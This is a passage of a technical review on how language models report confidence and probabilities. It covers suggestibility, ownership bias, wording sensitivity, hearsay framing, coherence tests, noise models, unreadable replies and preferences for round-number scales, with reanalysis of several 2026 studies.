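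Models may also treat the presence of a claim as evidence for it, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin call *suggestibility*. In their example, a model gives 90% confidence both to the claim that a man was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. The ownership study shows the same thing on a larger scale. The confidences for the four options of a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 135% and 243% when the options were in the user's turn, and to between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's. Much of the excess therefore occurs even when the options are not presented as the model's own.

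Suggestibility makes some sense for a system trained to predict human writing. People who state a birth year in print have usually checked it, so a stated claim is more likely to be true than a random one. A model that applied this pattern to its own replies would treat them as if an informed author had written them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that the model in their study behaves as though an answer would appear in its turn only if it had been confident in it. If the assistant's turns in the training data contain better answers than the user's turns, that would also explain the higher confidence in the assistant's answers.

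This explanation covers more of the evidence than the others. It predicts high confidence in incompatible claims, overconfidence in base models, and an effect of attribution even for answers the model never chose. It could also explain why confidence persists after the answer is removed, if the assistant's turn alone signals a competent author. But it was proposed after the results it explains, and none of these experiments varied how reliable the supposed author was. A direct test would tell the model that the assistant in the conversation had got most of its earlier questions wrong, and check whether the ownership bias shrinks or reverses.

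## How rewording the question changes the reported probability

*Wording sensitivity* is the change in a reported probability caused by rephrasing the same request. It is the wording effect *w* in the sum *R* = *T* + *b* + *w* + *e*, separate from the repeat error *e*. If the new prompt supplies different evidence or asks about a different event, the target *T* changes, and the reported probability should change too.

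If each wording is run only once, the difference between the reported probabilities includes both *w* and *e*. With the earlier standard deviations of 0.08 for wording and 0.03 for repeats, the difference between two runs of one prompt would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.0009) = 0.042. For single runs of two wordings, it would be √(2 × 0.0073) = 0.121.

A comparison can just as easily mix *w* with a change of target. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an integer from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels, and a decision to answer or pass, and concludes that confidence is not a stable property of the model. But in the last format a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two and a pass scores zero, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Two models with the same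 confidence could reasonably decide differently if one gave less weight to the score. Phrases that convey the user's own attitude, such as "I'm sure it's Canberra", also go beyond rewording.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three scores for how confidence changes when language varies. Each score is computed from several answers to each question, without knowing which answer is right.

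*Robustness* measures how little confidence changes when the prompt is reworded. The researchers phrased the instruction to answer in ten ways, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", without changing the question. They kept the prompts that produced an answer with the same meaning as the first prompt's, took the standard deviation of the confidences, averaged it over questions and subtracted the result from 1. *Stability* measures how little confidence changes between answers to the same prompt that share a meaning. The researchers sampled ten answers from one prompt at temperature 0.7, had GPT-4o group them by meaning, and did the same calculation within the largest group. For both scores, 1 means that confidence never changed.

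*Sensitivity* measures whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\bigl|\Delta_i(\text{largest},\text{smallest})-\Delta_i(\text{largest},\text{largest})\bigr|$$

Here Δ is the average absolute difference in confidence between answers from the two groups named. Asked for the capital of the ancient Chinese state of Cao Wei, Qwen2.5 14B gave the correct answer, Luoyang, once in English and once in Chinese characters, and also gave a different answer. It stated 95% confidence in both versions of Luoyang and 85% in the other answer, so stability on this question is 1 and sensitivity is 0.10. With P(True), the same model gave 1.00 to Luoyang and 0.00 to the other answer, so sensitivity is 1.

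The study covered 10 methods of estimating confidence, 11 models and 1,000 test questions from each of four sets of factual questions. The table shows averages across models for the TriviaQA questions.

| Method | What it uses | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Number the model writes | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Sequence likelihood | Token probabilities of the answer | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
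| Boosted probability | Token probabilities, adjusted for dominant tokens | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, rescaled on training questions | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| P(True) | Probability of a "True" verdict | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Attention score | Statistic of the model's attention | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Hidden score | Statistic of the model's internal state | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
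| SAPLMA | Classifier on the state at the end of the answer | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| P(IK) | Classifier on the state at the end of the question | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Calib1 | Second model that reads question and answer | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The hidden score has the best ECE in the table and almost no sensitivity. A simulation in the paper explains how this can happen. Give each question its own chance *q* of a right answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let a method report *q* whatever the answer says. The reports match the frequencies, so the ECE is essentially zero. The expected Brier score is

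$$\int_0^1 q(1-q)\,dq=\tfrac{1}{6}\approx0.17$$

and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, because right answers come more often from easy questions. These would be excellent results for any real method. Yet if the model answers Canberra in one run and Sydney in the next, the method gives both the same confidence, so its sensitivity is zero. P(IK) is a real method of this type, since it reads the model's state before the answer exists.

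Stated confidence shows a similar pattern but is not well calibrated. Its sensitivity ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 across the four question sets, which is consistent with Seo and colleagues' finding that replacing the answer with a different one often barely changes the stated confidence.

As in Seo and colleagues' test, pairs of wrong answers can lower the score without any fault in the method. Xia and colleagues therefore separated pairs of groups that were both right or both wrong from pairs in which only one was right. For P(True), sensitivity rose from 0.231 in the first set to 0.347 in the second. For stated confidence, it rose only from 0.084 to 0.089, and the low score in the second set is much harder to excuse because none of those pairs were both wrong.

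High sensitivity also does not show that a method favors right answers. The formula ignores direction, so a method that favored wrong answers would score just as well. In the simulation, a method that reported 0 or 1 at random had a sensitivity of 0.18, about the same as sequence likelihood on the real questions. The random method's stability was only 0.72, though, so sensitivity and stability need to be read together.

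The average robustness of 0.986 for stated confidence probably overstates how stable it is under rewording. The ten prompts varied only the instruction to answer, not the later request for a confidence. When Xia and colleagues varied that request instead, robustness fell to 0.913, which means the average standard deviation was 0.087 instead of 0.014, about six times as large. However, some of the seven versions of the request also changed the numerical scale or asked for a verbal label. The main test also excluded every prompt that changed the answer (12% to 36% of prompts, depending on the question set), although a user who rephrases a question may get a new answer as well as a new confidence.

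Averages near 1 can hide large swings in confidence on single questions. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers to a question about the element with the symbol Ti under all ten prompts, but it stated 100% confidence in five cases and 0% in the other five. The question mistakenly gives the element's atomic number, 22, as its atomic weight, so the stated confidence may have referred to the answer in some cases and to the false premise in others.

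### "Something else you learned" and "someone said"

Rewording how a prompt introduces a piece of evidence can change how much weight the evidence deserves. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested this with short scenes, each paired with a hypothesis. For example, if the ground is wet and people carry umbrellas, it has probably rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby would weaken that conclusion. Each scene had one sentence that strengthened the hypothesis and one that weakened it. The prompt introduced one of these sentences with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and the model then reported the probability of the hypothesis.

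The outcome measure is the average movement in the expected direction. With *p*₀ as the report before the new sentence, and *p*₊ and *p*₋ as the reports after the strengthening and the weakening sentence, it is

$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(p_+-p_0)-(p_--p_0)\bigr]=\tfrac{1}{2}(p_+-p_-)$$

so the starting report cancels out. Jhang ran 15 model configurations, on 240 scenes for two of them and 120 for the rest. Two configurations differed only in reasoning effort and two ran the same model in different places, so there were 13 distinct models. All 15 moved in the expected direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them the movement was significantly smaller after "someone said", by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, with a reduction of 0.9, and Qwen3.5 4B, with an increase of 0.6.

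Jhang also ran 20 of the scenes twice with identical prompts, so the effect of the phrase can be compared with the variation between repeats. The table covers the seven configurations with the most detailed results. A reversal is a shift opposite to the expected direction.

| Configuration | Movement after "learned" (points) | Reduction after "someone said" | Mean difference in movement between two runs | Reversals: "learned" → "someone said" |
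|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 14.6% → 17.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.2% → 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 5.0% → 7.9% |

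For the three open models at the top of the table, asking the same question again changed the result on a typical scene by more than the phrase did on average. For the commercial models, the phrase had the larger effect. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the repeat figure ignores signs while the reduction is an average in which opposite signs cancel. Because random changes cancel in that average, 240 scenes can reveal a two-point effect in a model as noisy as Qwen3 8B, even though the effect can't be distinguished from noise on a single scene.

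A smaller movement after hearsay may be perfectly rational. Call the new sentence *U* and the hypothesis *H*. Let *u* be the probability of *U* before anyone mentions it, and *q* its probability once someone has. If the report bears on *H* only through *U*, then

$$P(H\mid\text{report})-P(H)=\frac{q-u}{1-u}\,\bigl[P(H\mid U)-P(H)\bigr]$$

With *u* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.7, the fraction is 0.625. So if learning *U* as a fact would raise the probability of *H* from 50% to 80%, hearing it from someone should raise it to about 69%. The fraction is below 1 unless the report is certain to be true, so hearing *U* should shift the probability less than learning it as a fact would. The fraction is positive as long as the report makes *U* more likely, so the shift should still be in the same direction.

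Across the seven configurations, adding "someone said" reduced the shift in the reported probability by roughly 5% to 25%. The data can't show whether that reduction is too small, because there are no human probability estimates for these scenes. The reduction also differed between strengthening and weakening sentences. In OLMo-2, strengthening sentences raised the probability by 14.4 points when presented as facts and by 4.7 points when presented as hearsay, while weakening sentences had the same effect either way. In GPT-6.1 Sol, most of the reduction was for weakening sentences. The anonymity of the reports doesn't obviously justify either pattern.

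Reversals would be a clearer error, and they became more common in all seven configurations. Jhang concludes that reporting shifts the direction of movement. But noise can produce the same rise without any shift in direction. If the movement on a scene should be 10 points and repeat error has a standard deviation of 10 points, about 16% of measured movements will have the wrong sign. If the model then discounts the evidence by a fifth, reducing the movement to 8 points, the figure rises to 21%, though the model has only become more cautious. Many of the reversals were indeed small, with between 45% and 77% of those after "learned" measuring 10 points or less, depending on the configuration. Some labels are also doubtful, since the people who checked the original data judged about 9% of the weakening sentences to be strengthening.

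Noise does not account for the largest cases. One scene showed two college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence claimed that the players were all ten years old. The smaller of two Gemma 4 models went from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented this claim as something "learned", and from 80% to 100% when the prompt presented it as something "someone said". If the model had ignored the report as absurd, its answer would have stayed at 80%. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may hint that the speaker doubts the claim. If so, *q* could be lower than *u* and a reversal would be defensible, but an anonymous report alone is weak evidence for an answer of 100%.

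### Coherence tests

A model that reports a 70% chance of rain tomorrow should report a 30% chance of no rain. The second question rewords the first, so researchers can test for wording effects by checking whether the two probabilities add up to 100%, without knowing whether it rained. More generally, a set of reported probabilities is *coherent* if some probability distribution agrees with all of them.

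Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the profit that a bettor could guarantee against a model that traded at its own probabilities. Suppose the model reports 60% for rain and 50% for no rain. A bettor who sells the model half a unit of each bet collects 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, pays out 0.50 whether or not it rains, and keeps 0.05. For a single pair like this, the profit per unit staked is half the distance between the sum of the two probabilities and 1.

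In one study, 15 models reported the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in one of four ranges or in some combination of them, which made 14 events per stock. Each question went to a separate session. The mean profit available from betting against inconsistencies in a model's answers varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For a single pair of complementary events, a profit of 0.199 would mean that the two probabilities added up to about 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, so accuracy differed far less than coherence.

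Details in the prompt that had no bearing on returns could also make the profit about ten times as large for gpt-oss-120b. Adding a table of how often past returns fell in each range made the reports more coherent, but instructing the model to count those returns itself and then apply judgement made them much less coherent.

The guaranteed profit can't be negative, so random variation between sessions raises it even when a model's average reports are coherent. Potash (2026) tried to remove this effect in *Latent Coherence*. The test uses the law of total probability, which gives a claim's overall probability from its probability in each possible case. Suppose a claim appears in a news story whose source may be careful or careless. If a model gives a 60% chance that the source is careful, and puts the claim at 90% in that case and at 50% otherwise, it should put the claim at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4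 × 0.5 = 74% overall. The residual is the difference in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), between the overall probability the model reports directly and this calculated figure. If the model reported 80%, the residual would be 0.34.

Seven recent models answered some of these questions in three wordings. The average of three residuals contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracted that third from the mean of the squared averages to estimate the persistent part. Each wording had only one call, so "noise" here combines *w* and *e*. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean residual, 0.26, and similar noise. GLM's persistent part was 0.11, with an interval that included zero, while Gemini's was 0.28, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. When the wording changed, GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini's stayed away from zero, so rewording did not remove the contradictions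 among Gemini's judgements.

The most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had mean residuals of 0.08 and 0.12, less than two percentage points on the ordinary scale. Nearly all the models also passed the test that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1, which is now too easy for current models to separate good reports from bad.

Passing coherence tests is weak evidence that a model's reported probabilities are good. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a system that sorts items under three labels and always reports 1/3 for any one label and 2/3 for its complement. The system passes every coherence test in that study, but its probabilities give no information about the item. A model that reports 95% for every answer it gives and 5% for the complement is also coherent, no matter how often it is wrong.

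### The noise model of Costello and Watts

Incoherent reports can come from coherent judgements if something disturbs the reports at random. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed this to explain why people's probability estimates break the rules of probability. Suppose that a person estimates the chance of an event by going through *m* remembered episodes, *k* of which contain it. Without errors the estimate would be *p* = *k*/*m*. Now let the person misread each episode with probability *d*, in either direction. On average, *k*(1 − *d*) of the episodes with the event count correctly, and (*m* − *k*)*d* of those without it count by mistake. The expected report is

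$$\mathrm{E}[R]=\frac{k(1-d)+(m-k)d}{m}=(1-2d)\,p+d$$

With *d* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.95, the average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.86. An occurrence is as likely to be missed as a non-occurrence is to be counted, but an event with *p* = 0.95 occurs 19 times for every time it doesn't, so the errors lower the average.

The complement has *p* = 0.05 and an expected report of 0.14, and 0.86 + 0.14 = 1. The two shifts always cancel, so on average the complement test cannot detect this kind of noise. Finer divisions can. If exactly one of *n* events must happen, the expected reports add up to

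$$(1-2d)+nd=1+(n-2)d$$

which is 1.2 for four events and *d* = 0.1.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models, using 24 pairs of events about the weather and politics. For any events *A* and *B*, both of these expressions should equal zero:

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

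$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

The first expression adds *d* twice and subtracts it twice, so the noise cancels out and the average should be zero. The second has one more positive term than negative, so its average should be *d*. The language models' deviations grew with the surplus of positive terms, as they do in people, and were smaller in the larger models. But a model that reported 50% for everything would produce the same pattern, so this result shows that reported probabilities are pulled towards the middle, not that noise is the cause.

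Zhu and Griffiths prefer another explanation, the Bayesian Sampler, in which a reasoner imagines *N* cases and combines them with a prior belief centred on 50%. With a prior of strength *β*, the expected report is

$$\mathrm{E}[R]=\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,p+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

This is Costello and Watts's equation with *d* = *β*/(*N* + 2*β*). With *N* = 8 imagined cases and *β* = 1, *d* is 0.1, and a judgement of 0.95 again becomes 0.86. We therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts using average reports.

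Neither account explains the sums in the ownership study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, where the confidences for four options added up to as much as 315%. Under the noise model, every reading is a coin toss when *d* = 0.5, so each report averages 50% and four of them add up to 200%. Some other effect must raise the reports to produce larger sums.

The same goes for reports clustered between 80% and 100%. If *p* is the probability that the model would report without noise, which may itself be far from the truth, the noise shifts the average report by *d*(1 − 2*p*). This shift is negative whenever *p* is above one half. The average report E[*R*] is then *p* + *d*(1 − 2*p*), so *p* = (E[*R*] − *d*)/(1 − 2*d*). If a model's reports average 95%, *d* can be at most 0.05, because anything larger would require *p* to exceed 1. Even at *d* = 0.02, *p* would have to be about 97%. Noise of this kind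 would therefore make an overconfident model look slightly less overconfident than it is.

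## Response scales, round numbers and replies that break the requested format

Comparing reported probabilities requires a usable number from every reply, but a model asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 may write "fairly sure" or 120. This variation in how closely a model's replies keep to the requested format is called *instruction-following variability*. Researchers usually drop replies without a readable number and compute ECE or AUROC from the rest. Replies that keep to the format can still be uninformative if the model uses only a few values of the scale, such as 95 for nearly every question.

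### Replies without a readable number

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested open models with one to eight billion parameters and examined the confidence stated by five instruction-tuned ones. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five test sets, in five wordings. In a follow-up message, the researchers asked for a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0 and told the model to reply with only the number. The *parse rate* is the share of these replies in which a program found a valid number.

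Mistral 7B's parse rate depended heavily on how the researchers had phrased the earlier question. The table leaves out the fifth wording, which asked for written reasoning.

| Parse rate, Mistral 7B | Plain instruction | Instruction before the question | Three worked examples | No instruction | Plain instruction, confidence as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.002 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.988 | 0.324 |
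| MNLI (inference) | 0.046 | 0.346 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.134 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.006 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 0.994 | 0.100 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.206 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.776 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.424 | 0.996 | 0.286 | 0.952 | 0.642 |

The first four columns used the same request for a confidence. Most combinations worked well and a few failed almost completely, so the columns' average of 0.66 wrongly suggests a moderate problem everywhere. On SST-2 with the plain instruction, only one reply in 500 was usable. Some of the failures may come from the test program, which cut each confidence reply off after eight tokens. A reply that opened with a sentence could end before it reached the number.

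Dropping unreadable replies biases the average if the missing confidences differ from the rest. With a parse rate of *r*, the error in the mean is

$$\bar c_{\text{read}}-\bar c_{\text{all}}=(1-r)\,(\bar c_{\text{read}}-\bar c_{\text{unread}})$$

If the readable replies average 0.90 and the others would have averaged 0.50, a parse rate of 0.80 makes the published mean 0.08 too high. The missing values could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so at the MMLU-Pro parse rate of 0.424, the true mean could lie anywhere in a range 0.576 wide. A bias towards high confidence is plausible if models that are unsure tend to write hedges instead of numbers, as with the "maybe" replies that Michael and colleagues dropped. The parse rates alone can't confirm this bias.

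Karmakar and Chatterjee left out every combination with a parse rate below 0.80. Too little data is missing to overturn their main result on stated confidence, which is that all five models were overconfident by 60 to 78 points on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, had a mean confidence of about 83% and an accuracy of about 23%. Even if a fifth of its replies had been unreadable and all of those had meant 0%, its mean confidence would still have been 66%.

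The cutoff causes more trouble when researchers compare formats. Llama's overconfidence appeared to fall from 60 points with decimals to 32 with percentages, but the first figure averages three wordings of the question and the second comes from the only wording that passed the cutoff. The effect of the format therefore can't be separated from the effect of the change in wordings. The other four models' overconfidence changed by less than ten points.

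A program can also misread the answer. When the prompt asked for reasoning, the models had to put their answer letter on the last line, but the scoring program looked for it at the start of the reply. Mean accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.6% in the other wordings to 14.2%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer" raised accuracy to 75.5%, and having each model add a single answer letter after its finished reasoning raised it to 80.8%. A calibration test that used the faulty scores would have counted hundreds of right answers as confident mistakes.

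### A scale of 101 values, mostly unused

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, studied how models use the scale when they follow the requested format. Six models answered 1,000 MMLU questions, 1,319 GSM8K problems and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The prompt asked for an answer and a whole number between two limits, where the lower limit meant "no confidence at all" and the upper meant "absolute certainty". All main runs used temperature 0. The table shows the results for the usual scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the three question sets.

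| Model | Most common value (share of replies) | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values | Distinct values used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 79% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 (51.2%) | 83% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 76% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 79% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.79 |
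| Qwen3 30B | 100 (55.8%) | 71% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.74 |

The three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. When GPT-5.2 wrote 95, its most common value, it was right 85% of the time, which matches the overconfidence generally found in stated confidence.

Dai and Wang regard the favourite value as a default that reflects the frequency of number tokens in training text more than self-assessment. The preference for round numbers does appear in the models' token probabilities, so temperature 0 does not cause it. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B gave over 90% of their probability to multiples of five, and at temperature 1 GPT-5.2 still wrote multiples of five 88.1% of the time on MMLU. But the token-frequency explanation has limits, because a number chosen without regard to the question would have an AUROC of 0.5, and these models scored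 0.74 to 0.88.

The paper reports an entropy of 0.88 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies on GSM8K, which is too low to fit its other figures. Entropy measures how evenly replies spread over the available values. The model gave its most common value in 69.2% of replies and one of its three most common in 93.4%. Counting the second and third values as one, and all the rest as another, already gives an entropy of 1.12 bits, and separating them can only raise it. The paper's observation that models with lower entropy tend to discriminate less well therefore needs rechecking, but this inconsistency is not a reason to doubt the percentages.

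Rounding a well-calibrated probability to the nearest five percentage points adds only about 0.05²/12, or 0.0002, to the Brier score. The score worsens much more when a model gives the same number to answers whose chances of being right differ by much more than five points.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, showed that reporting only a few distinct confidence values limits the choice of cutoffs. Qwen3 32B used only eight values on all of SST-2, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. A company that wanted at least 98% accuracy on the cases it let the model decide would have to withhold at least 39.7% of answers, because the next cutoff down withholds the least confident 23.6% and gives 97.9% accuracy. Some published evaluations draw a straight line between such points, as if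 the method offered the cutoffs in between. When Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the line with steps, one confidence measure, the share of matching answers in four samples, fell from first to last among the five they compared.

Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits the model could have written:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, it contributes 87. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, it contributes 4, so the confidence is 91 where the model wrote 95. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only roughly true. On SST-2, the number of distinct confidence values rose from 8 to 630, and withholding 28.1% of answers was enough to reach 98% accuracy. Average AUROC over four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE fell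 only from 0.235 to 0.234. The method therefore gives users finer cutoffs but does little to reduce overconfidence, and it needs access to token probabilities.

### Metacognitive efficiency

Dai and Wang also varied the scale, and judged the results mainly by a ratio from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how well people tell signals from noise. Take a listener who must say whether a tone sounded. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is

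$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A listener who says "yes" on 84% of trials with a tone and 16% of those without has a *d′* of about 2. The listener also rates how sure each answer is. *Meta-d′* is the *d′* that an ideal listener would need in order to produce those ratings, and dividing it by the actual *d′* gives the metacognitive efficiency ratio, or M-ratio. With a meta-*d′* of 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, meaning that the ratings carry less information than the listener's answers show to be available.

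*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains the appeal of this approach, which aims to separate the quality of confidence ratings from skill at the task and from a general tendency to sound sure. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the framework where it applies, but notes that recent work has challenged the claim that the ratio is independent of task skill and of this tendency.

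Dai and Wang's formulas depart from the standard definition. They calculate meta-*d′* from the shares of right and wrong answers with confidence above a cutoff, set at 0.9 or 0.95 after rescaling all reports to 0–1. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones exceed the cutoff, meta-*d′* is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.366. The standard *d′* is calculated from the answers to the task, but Dai and Wang apply their meta-*d′* formula to the same confidence reports, with the cutoff at what they call the model's own decision criterion. Their ratio therefore compares two cutoffs on one set of reports, and would equal 1 if the cutoffs coincided.

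The published figures suggest that dividing meta-*d′* by *d′* to get the M-ratio adds little. Dividing each meta-*d′* by its M-ratio gives a *d′* between 1.8 and 2.0 for every model at every level of fineness, although GPT-5.2 got 81% of the questions right and Qwen3 30B only 68%. A measure of skill at the task should differ between these two models. GSM8K answers are also free-form numbers, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) points out that the ratio is undefined for open-ended questions. The results are best read as describing meta-*d′*, meaning how well confidence separates right from wrong answers at a high cutoff.

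### Finer, coarser and irregular scales

Five of the scales started at 0 and differed in how finely they were divided. Dai and Wang added a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, to this comparison. The ECE column averages their figures for the six main models.

| Scale | Mean meta-*d′*, seven models | Mean M-ratio, seven models | Mean ECE, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.142 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.123 |
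| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.100 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.123 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.128 |

The 0–20 scale produced the highest M-ratio for all seven models. Its gain over the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama 3 8B. On MMLU, the gain for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick stayed the same at temperatures of 0.3 and 1. The gain for GPT-5.2 also persisted with a prompt that cast the model as a calibrated forecaster and with one that reversed the meaning of the end points. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

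The gain may arise because models concentrate less on a single answer among 17, 18 and 19 than among 85, 90 and 95. Extra resolution can't explain it, because a step on the 0–20 scale is worth five points, the same as the spacing between the multiples of five that models already tend to give.

AUROC would be the natural check on this result, since it needs no cutoff, but Dai and Wang give it only for the 0–100 scale. There it ranks the six models in exactly the same order as the M-ratio, so the ratio does capture something real about differences between models. For differences between scales, a rough conversion is possible. If confidence follows normal curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, as their formula assumes, then

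$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

By this formula, switching from the 0–100 scale to 0–20 raises AUROC from 0.903 to 0.913 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.806 to 0.828 for Qwen3 30B, and the gains across the seven models range from 0.005 to 0.022. The formula's assumption is rough, since the measured AUROCs on the 0–100 scale were 0.88 and 0.74. The fall in ECE is direct evidence that the 0–20 scale improved calibration. The evidence that it helps models tell right answers from wrong ones is weaker, and that improvement is probably small.

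The fixed cutoff could also account for some of the coarse scales' poor results. Confidence above 0.9 means 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, but only the top value on the 0–10 and 0–5 scales.

The same applies to the tests in which Dai and Wang raised the lower limit. Little changed on a scale of 20 to 100, but on a scale of 60 to 100 the M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3 30B. Dai and Wang attribute the fall to models clustering near the top instead of spreading out over the new range. But a cutoff of 0.9 corresponds to 90 on the usual scale and 96 on this one, so a model that ignored the new limit and kept writing the same numbers would get a different meta-*d′*. Its AUROC would stay the same because the order of its reports had not changed. Calibration did worsen for all six models, and the ECE of GPT-5.2 doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

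Scales with irregular limits show how strong the preference for round numbers is. In the table, a reply counts as out of range if it falls outside the limits by more than 5% of the scale's width.

| Scale | Multiples of five: GPT-5.2 / Qwen3 30B | Out of range: GPT-5.2 / Qwen3 30B | M-ratio: GPT-5.2 / Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 94.2% / 95.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.92 / 0.62 |
| 0–97 | 89.1% / 92.8% | 0.5% / 1.2% | 0.90 / 0.60 |
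| 0–73 | 76.8% / 82.6% | 1.8% / 5.8% | 0.85 / 0.53 |
| 3–38 | 58.3% / 68.4% | 8.6% / 21.2% | 0.72 / 0.40 |

Seven of the 36 whole numbers from 3 to 38 are multiples of five, so a model with no preference would write them about 19% of the time. More than a fifth of Qwen3 30B's replies also fell clearly outside the range. Dai and Wang excluded replies that did not follow the format, so comparing this scale with 0–100 may again involve different sets of questions. In pilot runs that did not require a whole number, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90".

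Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found a similar drawback on problems whose correct probability follows from Bayes' rule. Four models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B, answered on scales of 0–100, 0–13 and 0–15. The two unfamiliar scales raised the mean error by 6.8 to 11.5 points after conversion to percentages. When the question contained percentages, 31% of replies on the 0–100 scale repeated one exactly, compared with under 2% on the other two. But once Jhang converted the replies to percentages and allowed for small differences, matches were about as common on the unfamiliar scales as on the 0–100 scale. An unfamiliar scale therefore makes copying harder to detect and may add a conversion that the model gets wrong.

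### Asking for five weighted estimates

Asking for several estimates is another way to get around a single favourite number. In Jhang's format, the model gives five probabilities, each with a weight for how likely it thinks that estimate is, and a program computes the weighted average. One item describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a notebook of birds, and asks how likely it is that he drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10:

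$$0.15(0.5)+0.30(1)+0.30(2)+0.15(3)+0.10(5)=1.925\%$$

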